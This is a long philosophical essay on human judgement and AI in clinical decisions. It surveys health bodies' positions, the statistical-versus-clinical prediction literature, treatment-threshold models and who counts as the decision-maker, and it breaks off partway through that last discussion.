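# Human judgement and AI systems in clinical decisions: the philosophical questions raised before deployment

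## What health bodies are asking, and the terms of the question

Clinical judgement is working out what is wrong with a particular patient, what may follow, and what to do about it. Hospitals and surgeries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as marking suspicious areas on scans, ranking emergency patients by urgency and suggesting diagnoses from symptoms. Nearly three in four EU countries use such tools in imaging, disease detection or clinical decisions, according to WAM's *74% of EU countries use AI tools in health services* (2026), a news agency's account of a joint study by the EU and the World Health Organization (WHO). Medical colleges, doctors' associations, ethics councils and regulators have been asking for most of a decade how far this should go. Some of their questions are for clinical trials or lawyers to settle. The rest are philosophical: what it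 is to judge a case, when a person may defer to a source she cannot question, and who deserves blame when a doctor and a machine go wrong together.

### One scan, two readings

Suppose a man of 74 falls on the stairs and has a chest scan to look for broken ribs. The radiologist, the doctor who interprets the scan, finds a broken rib. Software analysing the same images also marks a nine-millimetre spot in the left lung and gives it a high score for cancer. She had taken the spot for an old scar, and the software gives no reason for its score that she can check. To find out for certain, a colleague would have to put a needle into the lung, which can collapse it. The man has heart failure and has told his family doctor that he wants no more operations.

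Is the spot cancer, and how often is the software right about spots like this one when the radiologist disagrees with it? Should she follow the score, or may she set it aside, when she cannot see how the software produced it? Even if the score is correct, whether the man should have the needle biopsy depends on how he weighs a risky procedure against a cancer that may or may not shorten his life. If she dismisses the mark and the spot grows, or if she follows it and the biopsy of a harmless scar collapses his lung, his family will want someone to answer for it. That could be the radiologist, the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it.

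"Answering for it" can mean moral responsibility or liability. People are morally responsible for an outcome when it is right to praise or blame them for it, or to demand that they account for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A hospital can owe a patient's family money even if nobody there did anything blameworthy, and a doctor can deserve blame for a careless reading that hurt no one.

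In the example above, the software provides decision support, meaning that a clinician weighs its output before deciding. The hospital could instead have arranged for a high score to trigger a biopsy booking, or for a low score to file the scan as normal, without a doctor looking at the case. The same program, with no change to its code, would then be an autonomous system, meaning that its output takes effect on a patient's care without a clinician deciding the case.

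### Why the software is unlike older devices

For years, European regulators put software that processed mammograms in the same risk class as tongue depressors, according to *Medical Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a joint opinion of France's national ethics council for health (CCNE) and its council for digital ethics (CNPEN). This was always a poor comparison, and it has become worse as the software has changed. Engineers wrote the rules of older detection programs by hand, based on what radiologists knew. A current image reader is usually a neural network, a system of adjustable numerical weights. Developers give it many scans that people have labelled "tumour" or "fracture", and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels.

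Nobody wrote down the resulting rule, so nobody can just read it. People call such systems opaque because their users cannot follow the route from input to output. The rule can also be bad. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2019), from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, gives the example of an algorithm for choosing which pneumonia patients could safely go home. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This was true in the training records, because patients with asthma usually went to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. The researchers chose a rule-based system instead, so that they could find and remove such rules.

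Some systems can also keep learning while in use, and the program in the hospital then differs somewhat from the one the regulator examined. In 2022, French rules allowed only systems that had stopped learning.

### What the bodies have asked, and what they have ruled

The Academy, the umbrella body of the UK's medical royal colleges, produced mostly questions, drawing on interviews and two focus groups in 2018. Its chair, Carrie MacEwen, offered the result as a starting point for clinicians, ethicists and politicians. The Academy asks whether a doctor should always have the right to overrule a machine's diagnosis, and whether a machine should always have the right to overrule a doctor's. A hospital could already let a machine overrule doctors by forbidding staff to discharge any patient above a certain risk score.

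Other questions on the list concern the consequences of error. How many patients must a system help for each one it may harm, and how does that compare with the standard for a human clinician? Can doctors be expected to act on the output of a "black box", and must they explain it to the patient? Should patients always have a choice between a doctor's diagnosis and an algorithm's? Might clinicians suffer for harm they could not prevent or understand?

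The Academy does suggest that clinicians are accountable for using a tool wrongly, and that those who designed and checked the tool are accountable for faulty content. It concedes that this division may not hold because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. If a doctor accepts a faulty recommendation this way, the doctor has used the tool wrongly and the tool's content is also faulty.

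The Academy concentrated on decision support because it was generally agreed that tools that make decisions were "much further away". However, the US Food and Drug Administration had already cleared one for diabetic eye disease, IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and gives its result without a human specialist.

The French councils, answering a request from the prime minister, went further and laid down rules. They write that a practitioner can and should ignore the system where necessary, and that human control should extend over every stage of care, from ordering an examination to interpreting its result in context. This answers yes to the first half of the Academy's question. They reason that a diagnosis combines "algorithmic" thinking, which proceeds step by step or by probabilities, with "global" thinking, which draws on experience, intuition, prudence, discussion with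 colleagues and attention to what is particular in the case. The councils argue that AI extends algorithmic thinking, and that a doctor who relies too heavily on AI may miss what is specific to this patient, such as the heart failure and the wish for no more operations.

The argument is strongest against a program that receives only the scan. It is weaker against a language model that can process the man's whole record, including his doctor's note about operations, and the argument's defenders would then have to say what else the radiologist contributes. The councils accept that the fact that machines make mistakes is no objection by itself, since people make them too. But they think human deliberation puts a decision in perspective, whereas an uncritical user can reduce a system's verdict to a bare yes or no. Researchers need to test whether doctors really supply that perspective when a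 machine has already given its verdict, and the councils themselves ask for such studies.

The World Medical Association, which represents doctors internationally, adopted its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* at its General Assembly in Porto in October 2025, drawing, it says, on lessons from early deployments. The statement narrows the engineers' existing term "human in the loop" to "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician, not just any user, must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care. One reason it gives for close oversight is that AI, unlike traditional tools, may appear to learn and adapt without continuous human input. Performance can also drift as patients or clinical practice change.

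Taken literally, the definition rules out every autonomous system, including IDx-DR. Yet in the preamble the Association accepts that AI may perform independently in specific, well-defined tasks if it stays under human accountability, and it does not explain how the two fit together. Perhaps a physician could answer for a system's work without looking at each result, but then she would not have reviewed all its outputs. The wording has also changed. In the World Health Professions Alliance's *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026), delivered to WHO's member states in May, the World Medical Association joined dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists in asking that "licensed health professionals" keep final clinical authority. A nurse could meet that condition but not the one from Porto.

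The Association prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", partly because, it says, the framing helps doctors advocate to policymakers. A doctors' organisation has a stake in a rule that gives doctors the last word. That stake is a reason to spell out the argument for the rule, though it doesn't count against the rule itself.

Britain's Royal College of Physicians is more hesitant. In *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026), it says it has no definitive views or solutions on AI, because the technology and the understanding of it are still developing. It is definite, however, that AI must support clinical judgement and not replace it, and that doctors must be free to agree or disagree with an output. Its reason, which is close to the French one, is that good care depends on the patient's preferences, on frailty and on whether the end of life is near, as well as on the diagnosis.

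But the College also warns against assuming that human oversight will always catch a system's errors, because workload and experience affect how people check. Its example is electronic prescribing, where a pre-filled dose can unintentionally become the default. Similarly, a radiologist who has final authority but still has forty scans to read may rarely use that authority. The College and the Association also disagree about who is responsible for harm. The College holds that clinicians should not be liable for decisions by algorithms that they cannot fully understand or interrogate, while the Association always leaves final accountability with the physician.

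In the College's June 2025 survey of its members, 70% of the UK physicians who replied supported wide use of AI tools in the National Health Service. Asked about the risks, 73% worried about error, 54% about liability, 52% about the loss of clinical skills and 47% about outputs that nobody can explain. Of the 305 who answered a question about tools they had found themselves, 69% said they used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for clinical questions. Members chose whether to respond, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession. The answers do show that some doctors consult systems that hospitals have not chosen and regulators have not approved for this purpose.

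WHO has the widest reach of these organisations but says the least, in its 2026 texts, about who should make the final decision. The French councils note that WHO's 2021 guidance adopted their idea of a "human guarantee". In *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), a January report to WHO's Executive Board, the Director-General wrote that AI has outpaced regulators in many places and that health systems need frameworks for benchmarking, ethical use and accountability. He set no rule about clinical judgement. WHO is still preparing its next digital health strategy, for 2028 to 2033.

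WHO (2026) announced its latest ethics report on 21 September. It concerns research and makes recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators and funders. In *WHO calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research*, Rai summarises the concern that AI can move from experiment to product so quickly that a problem missed during research soon reaches patients. Some studies never come before an ethics committee because they use anonymised data and involve no participants directly.

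### Factual, legal and philosophical questions

These organisations tend to list very different kinds of questions together, and it helps to separate them by what would count as an answer.

A factual question is one that observation could answer, such as whether a radiologist who sees the software's marks misses fewer cancers than the same radiologist without them. Researchers can run a trial and count the missed cancers. A legal question, such as whether the man's family can claim compensation from the software company, is answered by the statutes, contracts and court decisions of a particular place. The answer may differ between France and England, and a parliament can change it.

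A philosophical question remains open after the facts and the law are settled. Suppose a radiologist ignored an AI system's score because the spot on the scan looked to her like a scar. The score was usually right, but she had no way to check it. A clinical trial can show how reliable the score was, and a court can decide who pays, but we would still not know whether she deserves blame. Legislators can make the manufacturer liable by passing a law, but the law would not change whether she was at fault.

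Most of the questions on the Academy's list mix factual, legal and philosophical issues. The doctor's right to overrule the machine, for example, raises the factual question of how often she is correct when they disagree, and the legal question of whether the law protects her if she departs from its advice. Neither answer settles whether her accountability to the patient should give her the last word even where her record is worse than the machine's.

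A technical setting can hide the same mixture of fact and value. The software marks a spot only when its score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but also flags more harmless scars. The CCNE and CNPEN describe this trade-off and add that developers usually choose the balance and doctors rarely do. Researchers can measure how many errors of each kind a cut-off produces, but more scans cannot settle how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to find one cancer earlier, because that is a value judgement. Whoever sets the cut-off makes that judgement, perhaps without realising it.

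### Must the philosophy come first?

None of these bodies demands that anyone settle the philosophical questions before hospitals use AI.

The World Medical Association comes closest to asking for philosophical questions to be raised before deployment. It requires "rigorous ethical and health equity impact assessments", fitted to the setting and the population, before clinical deployment, and asks for validation in real conditions before widespread adoption. Such an assessment concerns one system in one place, and covers matters such as which patients the system may fail and what safeguards the hospital has. A committee can complete one while its members disagree about the nature of responsibility, but they must take some view of which harms are acceptable. The assessment therefore relies on a philosophical assumption that nobody has had to defend.

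The French councils are more candid about what remains unresolved. They write that there is currently no ethically satisfactory way to ensure a fair assessment of a diagnosis made with these systems. They still advise care teams and patients not to give up the benefits, as long as people keep control. The Royal College of Physicians asks for robust regulation and looks to a National Commission, which the UK's medicines regulator set up in 2025, to recommend it.

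UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, an account from the UN's regional information centre, reports a different condition from an online forum that WHO's European office ran in late 2025. Participants from 105 countries wanted ethics to be part of the daily running of a health system, not a set of principles applied once at deployment. They were also willing to delay or reject a tool that nobody could govern responsibly. Their test is whether institutions are ready, rather than whether philosophers agree. These views are the participants' own and do not represent WHO's formal position.

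There is still a case for asking for more. The physician-in-the-loop rule rests on the assumption that a doctor's final authority protects patients or matters in itself, and if that is wrong, patients are the ones harmed. But delay can also harm patients, since some of these systems find lesions that people miss. In Europe, at least, it is too late to settle every question before deployment begins. Hans Kluge, WHO's regional director, said in July 2026 that two-thirds of the region's 53 countries were already deploying AI diagnostics and only one in twelve had a strategy for governing AI, as WAM reported in *WHO warns of AI governance gap in European hospitals* (2026).

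## What clinical judgement consists of

Whether a doctor should make the final decision depends partly on what she adds to it. Clinical judgement covers several tasks, and a program may do some of them better than she does and others not at all.

### Five steps in one decision

For the man of 74 with the nine-millimetre spot in his lung, someone has to gather the findings: the images, his age, his smoking history, the heart failure and any earlier scans. She then estimates the probability that the spot is cancer and forecasts what would follow from each option, which might be a needle biopsy now, another scan in three months, or no more tests. Someone also has to decide how good or bad each possible outcome would be, since the scan can't show how bad a collapsed lung is compared with losing a year of life. Finally, someone commits to an option by booking the biopsy or writing in the notes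 that there will be none.

Gathering and estimating establish what is wrong with the patient. Forecasting covers what may happen next, and valuing and committing determine what to do.

A doctor's suspicions affect what she looks for. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, discuss sepsis, a condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. The current criteria for sepsis in children require a suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor has ordered a laboratory test for one. A program that learns from such records therefore learns partly from doctors' suspicions. It may also miss whether a patient is getting worse or recovering, even when this is obvious at the bedside. Two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, can have the same measurements at noon, and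 a program that receives only those measurements will give both the same forecast.

Doctors seem to be weakest at combining the findings. Sokol and colleagues put the error rate at one or two per cent in visual specialities such as radiology and around fifteen per cent in many other areas of medicine. They report that most diagnostic errors come from poor synthesis rather than ignorance. Doctors stick to a first impression or stop looking before they have all the evidence, and both habits appear to be more common among experts.

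### Judgement as practical wisdom

Many philosophers of medicine would say that a list of steps leaves out what makes a doctor's judgement good. Their view goes back to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* described practical wisdom as the ability to see what to do in particular circumstances. This takes knowledge of particulars as well as general knowledge. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is good for them. Knowledge of particulars comes with experience, so Aristotle thought a young person could be good at geometry but not yet practically wise. He classed medicine as a craft, so calling good doctors practically wise stretches his idea.

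The physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, writing with David Thomasma, did the most to apply the idea of practical wisdom to medicine. In their account, a clinician asks what is wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. The last question governs the others, because a treatment can be technically correct and still be wrong for the patient.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that much skilled knowledge is tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully put it into words. One of his examples in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches, and the expert's commentary seems made up. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs, and then scars and signs of disease, without having been given a rule that could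 replace that practice.

Mussie (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, applies this tradition to AI in African hospitals. He quotes the literary scholar Kathryn Montgomery, who wrote that a good enough program could replace any doctor if clinical reasoning consisted only of spotting patterns or applying rules. For Mussie, judgement also includes interpreting a patient's situation and responding to it morally. In his research with colleagues in Ethiopia, staff treating drug-resistant tuberculosis described "family-like" relationships with patients and said that they adapted treatment protocols to patients' circumstances. This is good evidence of how the staff understand their work, but not of whether the patients with adapted protocols did better.

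The argument from tacit knowledge no longer works well as a case against machines. Tacit knowledge was an obstacle for programs whose rules engineers had to write by hand, but a neural network learns from labelled scans without anyone stating the rule, much as Polanyi's student learned from many examples with an expert's comments. Montgomery's sentence also reads differently now. Mussie concedes that machine-learning systems sometimes outperform clinicians on narrow diagnostic tasks, so his case rests mainly on interpretation and moral response.

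The remaining component, practical wisdom about particulars, is vague. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a philosophical paper on machine-learning decision aids, points out that ethicists often tell clinicians to use practical wisdom to balance competing principles. This amounts to saying that good judgement is necessary. It gives clinicians no guidance on how to judge, and it doesn't help anyone else find out whether they judge well. Their estimating and forecasting, at least, can be tested by recording their predictions and comparing them with what happens.

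### The case for formulas

Researchers have compared expert judgement with statistical prediction since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared prison psychiatrists' forecasts of success on parole with a simple count of favourable facts about each prisoner. The classic work is Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl, an American psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, compared two methods of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, a formula or table turns the same facts into a prediction, and anyone who applies it gets the same result. About 20 studies had tried both by then. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic)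 Prediction Procedures*, report that the statistical method did as well or better in every one.

In 1941 the researcher Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It added up 30 weighted ratings from each patient's history and psychiatric examination. Wittman chose the weights by judgement, with help from earlier studies, and did not fit them to the patients. The hospital's psychiatrists made their forecasts at a conference before treatment. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right for about 90% and the psychiatrists for about 52%. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Over all 343 patients, including those with outcomes in between, they work out at roughly 81% and 45%. Staff rated the outcomes, probably with some knowledge of the forecasts, which would have made the psychiatrists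 look more accurate than they were.

Several of the scale's 30 ratings were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" than "oral". Such impressions could be useful inputs to the formula, whatever one thinks of them. Meehl made a claim about how to combine findings and left open who should gather them. A skilled clinician might be the best available judge of whether a patient is withdrawn, and still be worse than a formula at working out what follows from that.

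The largest test is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports it in full, and Grove and Meehl had described its design four years earlier. The researchers searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that used both clinical judgement and a formula to predict human behaviour or a health matter, such as a diagnosis or the result of a treatment. They found 136, with 617 separate comparisons. They excluded studies in which the two methods had judged different people, since one method might have had the easier cases. They also required that both methods use the same information, or that one use only part of what the other had. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians.

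For each study, Grove and colleagues took the median difference in accuracy between formulas and clinicians, and counted it only if it was large enough to matter, for example if a formula was right 60% of the time and clinicians 50%. By that standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, which disappointed the researchers, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better.

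These numbers probably understate the share of ties, because the researchers had to leave out studies that reported only "no significant difference" and gave no accuracy figures. The studies also range from medical diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy, so not all of them concern clinical decisions. But a tie between clinician and formula still favours the formula if it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient at a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

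In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout summarise the findings as the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling, which holds that a statistical rule given the same evidence as a human expert is at least as reliable, and usually more so. They state it for social prediction, such as forecasting how people will behave, so it should not be applied to every clinical question without checking.

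Defenders of practical wisdom object that statistics describe groups, while the doctor is treating one person. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a doctor who recommends a risky operation to you. You ask how often it works and how many people die of it. The doctor says, "Why are you asking me about statistics?", and tells you that you are unique. You would be right to be dissatisfied, because unless the doctor knows exactly what will happen to you, the frequencies are the best guide to what might happen.

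They do accept one real difficulty behind the complaint, which is that a patient belongs to many groups and the frequencies differ between them. Their example is the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die within a year. His heart-valve disease raised it, and his daily five-mile walk lowered it. Each figure is correct for its own group. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group that still has enough people to give a stable figure, but ten yes-or-no facts already make 1,024 groups, and there is no sharp threshold for "enough".

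Grove and Meehl argue that a formula that has greatly outperformed clinicians elsewhere will probably keep some of that advantage in a new clinic, unless there is positive reason to think the new patients are very different. Mussie gives such a reason for many African hospitals, which is that developers often train AI systems on data that include very little about local patients, diseases and living conditions. A hospital can check whether the advantage remains by counting hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

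### How much room the broken leg leaves

Meehl himself came up with the best-known argument for overriding a formula. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives a probability of 0.84 for Professor X on Friday night. Nobody would stick to that figure after learning that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but in this case the broken leg determines whether he goes. Medicine has many such rare facts, and Grove and Meehl agree that together they could affect a sizeable group of patients.

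It is tempting to conclude that doctors should override formulas whenever they see something special in the case. Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer. Where doctor and formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. In each of those, exactly one of them is right. Let d be the share of cases in which they disagree, and c the share of those disagreements in which the doctor is right. Then

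doctor's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d(2c − 1),

which is above zero only when c is more than one half. If doctors' overrides were right more often than wrong, doctors would beat formulas overall. The studies show that they don't, and so, the argument concludes, their overrides tend to be wrong.

Suppose a doctor and a formula disagree about 20 patients in 100, and the formula is ten percentage points more accurate overall. The doctor must then have been right about only 5 of those 20.

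The algebra is correct, but it does not justify a ban on overriding the formula. As Grove and Meehl point out, those 20 disagreements may be of two kinds. In some, the doctor has noticed a broken leg. In the rest, she has noticed nothing special and has just weighed the same facts differently from the formula, and perhaps differently from how she weighed them last week. Suppose 3 of the 20 are real broken legs and she is right about all of them, but she is right about only 2 of the other 17. A hospital that forbade all overriding would get 15 of the 20 right. If it allowed only those 3 overrides, it would get 18 right. If it talked her out of those 3 but let her override the formula in the other 17, it would get only 2 right.

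Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that clinicians might occasionally override a formula, but only when the case for doing so is very clear. In 1996, they knew of no study that had examined whether such deliberate overrides improve accuracy. In the many studies where clinicians and formulas tied, c must have been close to one half, so disagreeing with the formula did not reduce accuracy on average.

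The hip cast is convincing because the leg is almost certainly broken and people in hip casts almost never go to the cinema. In most of the special circumstances that clinicians cite, neither the fact nor its implication is as certain. Suppose the radiologist finds a scan from ten years ago that shows the same spot at the same size, and the software had only the new images. Her evidence is then almost as good as the hip cast, because anyone can look at the old scan and lung cancers rarely stay the same size for ten years. If she can say only that the spot looks like a scar to her, she is offering a second estimate from the same evidence, and such estimates have not had a good record.

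The man's wish to have no more operations may be a very good reason not to act on the score. But it gives her no reason to doubt the score, because it has no bearing on whether the spot is cancer.

### Reasons given afterwards

The reasons people give for their choices are not always the ones that moved them. A doctor who overrides a formula can usually say why, but this may be less of an advantage over software that gives no reasons than it seems. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. The shoppers seem to have looked for a plausible reason and sincerely reported it as theirs.

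In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that a simple weighted sum of findings, fitted to a clinician's own past judgements, usually gave more accurate diagnoses than the clinician did. Grove and Meehl call this the Goldberg paradox. The sum applies the clinician's weights more consistently than the clinician does. Clinicians often describe their reasoning as a matter of subtle patterns, in which the meaning of one finding depends on the others. If a simple sum can replace a clinician's judgement, those patterns may contribute less to it than she believes.

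People who believe in tacit knowledge hold that experts cannot fully say how they know, so they cannot also assume that a doctor's explanation shows how she reached her conclusion. The explanation can still be useful. A ten-year-old scan is evidence that a spot is harmless even if the radiologist had made up her mind before she found the scan, and a colleague can check it. A stated reason should therefore be judged by whether it holds up, and a feeling that the spot looks like a scar gives a colleague very little to check.

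### From a probability to a treatment

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes matter more to patients than others. A doctor deciding how to act on a probability therefore needs a way to account for the size of the harms and benefits. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked one out in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation and extends it.

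Imagine a patient who may have a blood clot in the lung. No further test is available, and the doctor must decide whether to give an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding. There are four possible results, and each gets a number for how good it is, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health:

- U1: the patient has a clot and gets the drug
- U2: the patient has no clot and gets the drug
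- U3: the patient has a clot and does not get the drug
- U4: the patient has no clot and does not get the drug

The net benefit of treating someone who has the disease is B = U1 − U3. The net harm of treating someone who does not have it is H = U4 − U2. If p is the probability of a clot, the expected value of treating is pU1 + (1 − p)U2, and the expected value of not treating is pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Subtracting the second from the first shows that treating is better when

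pB > (1 − p)H.

The two sides are equal at the treatment threshold, p*:

p* = H / (H + B).

Treatment is justified only when the probability that the patient has the disease is above a threshold, p*. The threshold is low for a very beneficial and fairly safe drug, so it can make sense to treat a disease that the patient probably does not have.

Suppose, using invented values, that H is 0.02 and B is 0.08. The threshold is then 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20. An AI system estimates the probability of a clot at 0.25, so the doctor should give the drug. Now suppose the next patient has the same estimate and does not differ in any medical fact, but he has watched his sister live with the effects of a bleed in the brain and counts the harm of the drug three times as heavily. H becomes 0.06, and the threshold rises to 0.06 / 0.14, or about 0.43, so the same estimate favours waiting.

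This calculation keeps B fixed, but the drug can cause bleeding in patients with a clot as well as those without one, and B is the drug's benefit minus that harm. If the benefit before subtraction is 0.10, tripling the weight of the harm also reduces B from 0.08 to 0.04, and the threshold rises to 0.60. Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the formula, which includes a term for the patient's values, gives the same result.

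Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), deals with cases where the doctor could also order a test. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, she should neither test nor treat; above the upper one, she should treat without testing; between them, she should test. This approach fits the man with the spot in his lung, since a biopsy is a test. If he would refuse every treatment for lung cancer, no result could change what happens next, and the biopsy would expose him to risk for nothing. The doctor would have to ask him which treatments he would refuse, because "no more operations" might not rule out radiotherapy.

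Clinicians have never widely adopted the model. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that its thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from those doctors use. They suggest that people do not always maximise expected value and that users often apply the formula to the wrong question. Suppose a patient has already had a clot, and the doctor is deciding whether to continue the drug to prevent another. The relevant probability is now that of a future clot. If the drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, then treatment is worthwhile once the risk of a new clot exceeds 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed three times as bad as a clot, the threshold is 7.5%. A doctor who receives "probability 0.05" from a program therefore has to know what it is a probability of.

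### The values inside a recommendation

If a system reports a 25% chance of a clot, someone else must still choose the probability at which to treat, whereas a recommendation to "give anticoagulant" already applies such a threshold. Anyone who knows the threshold, p*, can work out how the harm of a needless prescription (H) was weighed against the benefit of a needed one (B): H/B = p*/(1 − p*). With a threshold of 0.20, the harm counts as a quarter of the benefit, and with a threshold of 0.43, it counts as about three quarters.

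Even a bare probability reflects values. Someone chose to predict clots rather than, say, how the patient will feel in a year, and someone chose which cases to label as clots in the training data. But a recommendation, unlike a probability, also requires someone to have decided how bad a bleed is for this patient.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, built an ethical argument on this kind of concern. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

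1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends partly on how that patient values the possible outcomes.
2. A system that recommends treatments relies on some valuation of those outcomes.
3. If the valuation is fixed and hidden, some patients will get recommendations that do not fit their values, and neither they nor their doctors will be able to tell.
4. Patients should share in decisions about their treatment, and those decisions should reflect their values.

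An AI system with fixed and hidden values would bring back paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient. McDougall concludes that medical AI should be "value-flexible", able to respond to each patient's values and goals and to help doctor and patient decide together.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disputed this in the same journal, and Debrabander and Mertes (2021) later returned to the exchange in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. One reply in the debate is that such a system gives advice, and the doctor and patient still decide. Formally they do, but a doctor can adjust advice to a patient's values only if she can see which values are already in it. She can redo the calculation for the man who dreads a bleed if the system shows her "probability 0.25, threshold 0.20", but not if it shows only "treatment recommended".

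A better objection is that doctors have fixed and hidden values too. A surgeon who always recommends surgery may never have considered what she assumes about her patients. The argument then applies to recommendations from doctors as well as software, and gives no special reason to prefer the doctor's. Software mainly changes the scale, since the same assumption can reach every hospital that buys the product, whereas patients who change surgeons may at least find one with a different bias. Fixed values also do no harm when one option is far better by any values a patient is likely to hold. For example, a system can recommend antibiotics for bacterial meningitis without anyone first asking about the patient's attitude to risk.

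The most interesting reply is that a system could itself ask patients about their values. McDougall allows for this, and thinks AI could build explicit reflection on values into the decision. A program might describe a clot and a bleed, ask the patient to compare them, and adjust the threshold for treatment to match. It would have more time for this than most doctors, and need not be biased towards a particular treatment. If that worked, patients would no longer need a clinician to help them weigh the outcomes, and anyone who still wanted a human to make the final decision would need a different argument, such as that only a moral agent may decide.

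Including a patient's values in the formula would be hard to do well. Suppose the patient says that he minds the drug's harm three times as much as the average person does. His threshold is 0.43 or 0.60, depending on how the designers put this into the formula. An estimate of 0.50 would lead to treatment under the first threshold and waiting under the second, so the result depends partly on somebody's judgement about what he meant.

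Someone must also decide whose values the program should ask for. In Mussie's research on the care of older people in Ethiopia, the family's involvement could outweigh both the patient's preferences and the practitioner's advice. In those families, a program that questioned only the patient would favour the patient's values over the relatives', but if it questioned everyone, it would need a rule for handling disagreements.

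*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* goes further and objects to treating patients only as a source of values. It argues that patients can reason about the evidence too, and that clinicians should treat them as partners in interpreting a system's output. The man with the spot might remember a doctor mentioning a shadow on his lung twenty years ago, which would prompt the radiologist to look for the old scan. He might also explain that when he told his family doctor "no more operations", he was thinking of his heart and had never imagined that anyone would find something in his lung. He could bring up either point himself in a conversation, whereas a questionnaire could catch it only if its designers had thought to ask.

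## When a system supports a decision and when it makes one

Most medical bodies that have taken a position want AI to support a clinician's decision, not make it. But "support" has at least three meanings. It can refer to a product's intended use, when the manufacturer sells the software as advice for a clinician to weigh. It can refer to formal authority, when the law or the hospital's rules give the clinician the last word. Or it can refer to influence, meaning how much the clinician's own thinking affects what happens to the patient.

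A system's intended role can easily differ from its role in practice. The company that makes the radiologist's lung software sells it as advice, and her hospital lets her ignore it. But if she books a biopsy whenever the score is high, her own view of the spot doesn't affect the decision. Conversely, if a doctor puts a puzzling case to a general-purpose chatbot and checks each suggestion against the patient's notes, the doctor is still making the decision, even though the chatbot's maker never intended it as decision support.

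### Three tests for who decided

A manufacturer fixes the intended use before any patient arrives, so it cannot show who decided a particular case. Three questions about the case itself are more useful:

1. Who signs? This is the person whose name is on the order or the report.
2. Who could have decided otherwise? This is anyone who had the authority, the information and the time to reach a different decision before the output took effect.
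3. Whose change of mind would have changed the result? For software, a "change of mind" just means a different output.

The signature is the easiest to check and the least informative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, is a contract with a US company whose AI renews prescriptions. It protects clinicians from action by the state's licensing division if they take part "solely by being the named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient. The contract therefore provides for the possibility that a clinician signs for a renewal without having decided anything.

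Asking who could have decided otherwise is a better test, but it can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the hospital's computer automatically books a biopsy whenever the score is above 80. The man's score is above 80, but the radiologist hasn't seen it. She concludes for her own reasons that he needs a biopsy and books one. She decided on the biopsy, even though she could not have prevented it. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used examples with this structure to argue that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided. Someone can also pass the test without having made the decision. A doctor with full authority and ten spare minutes could have decided otherwise, so she passes even if she never looks at the scan.

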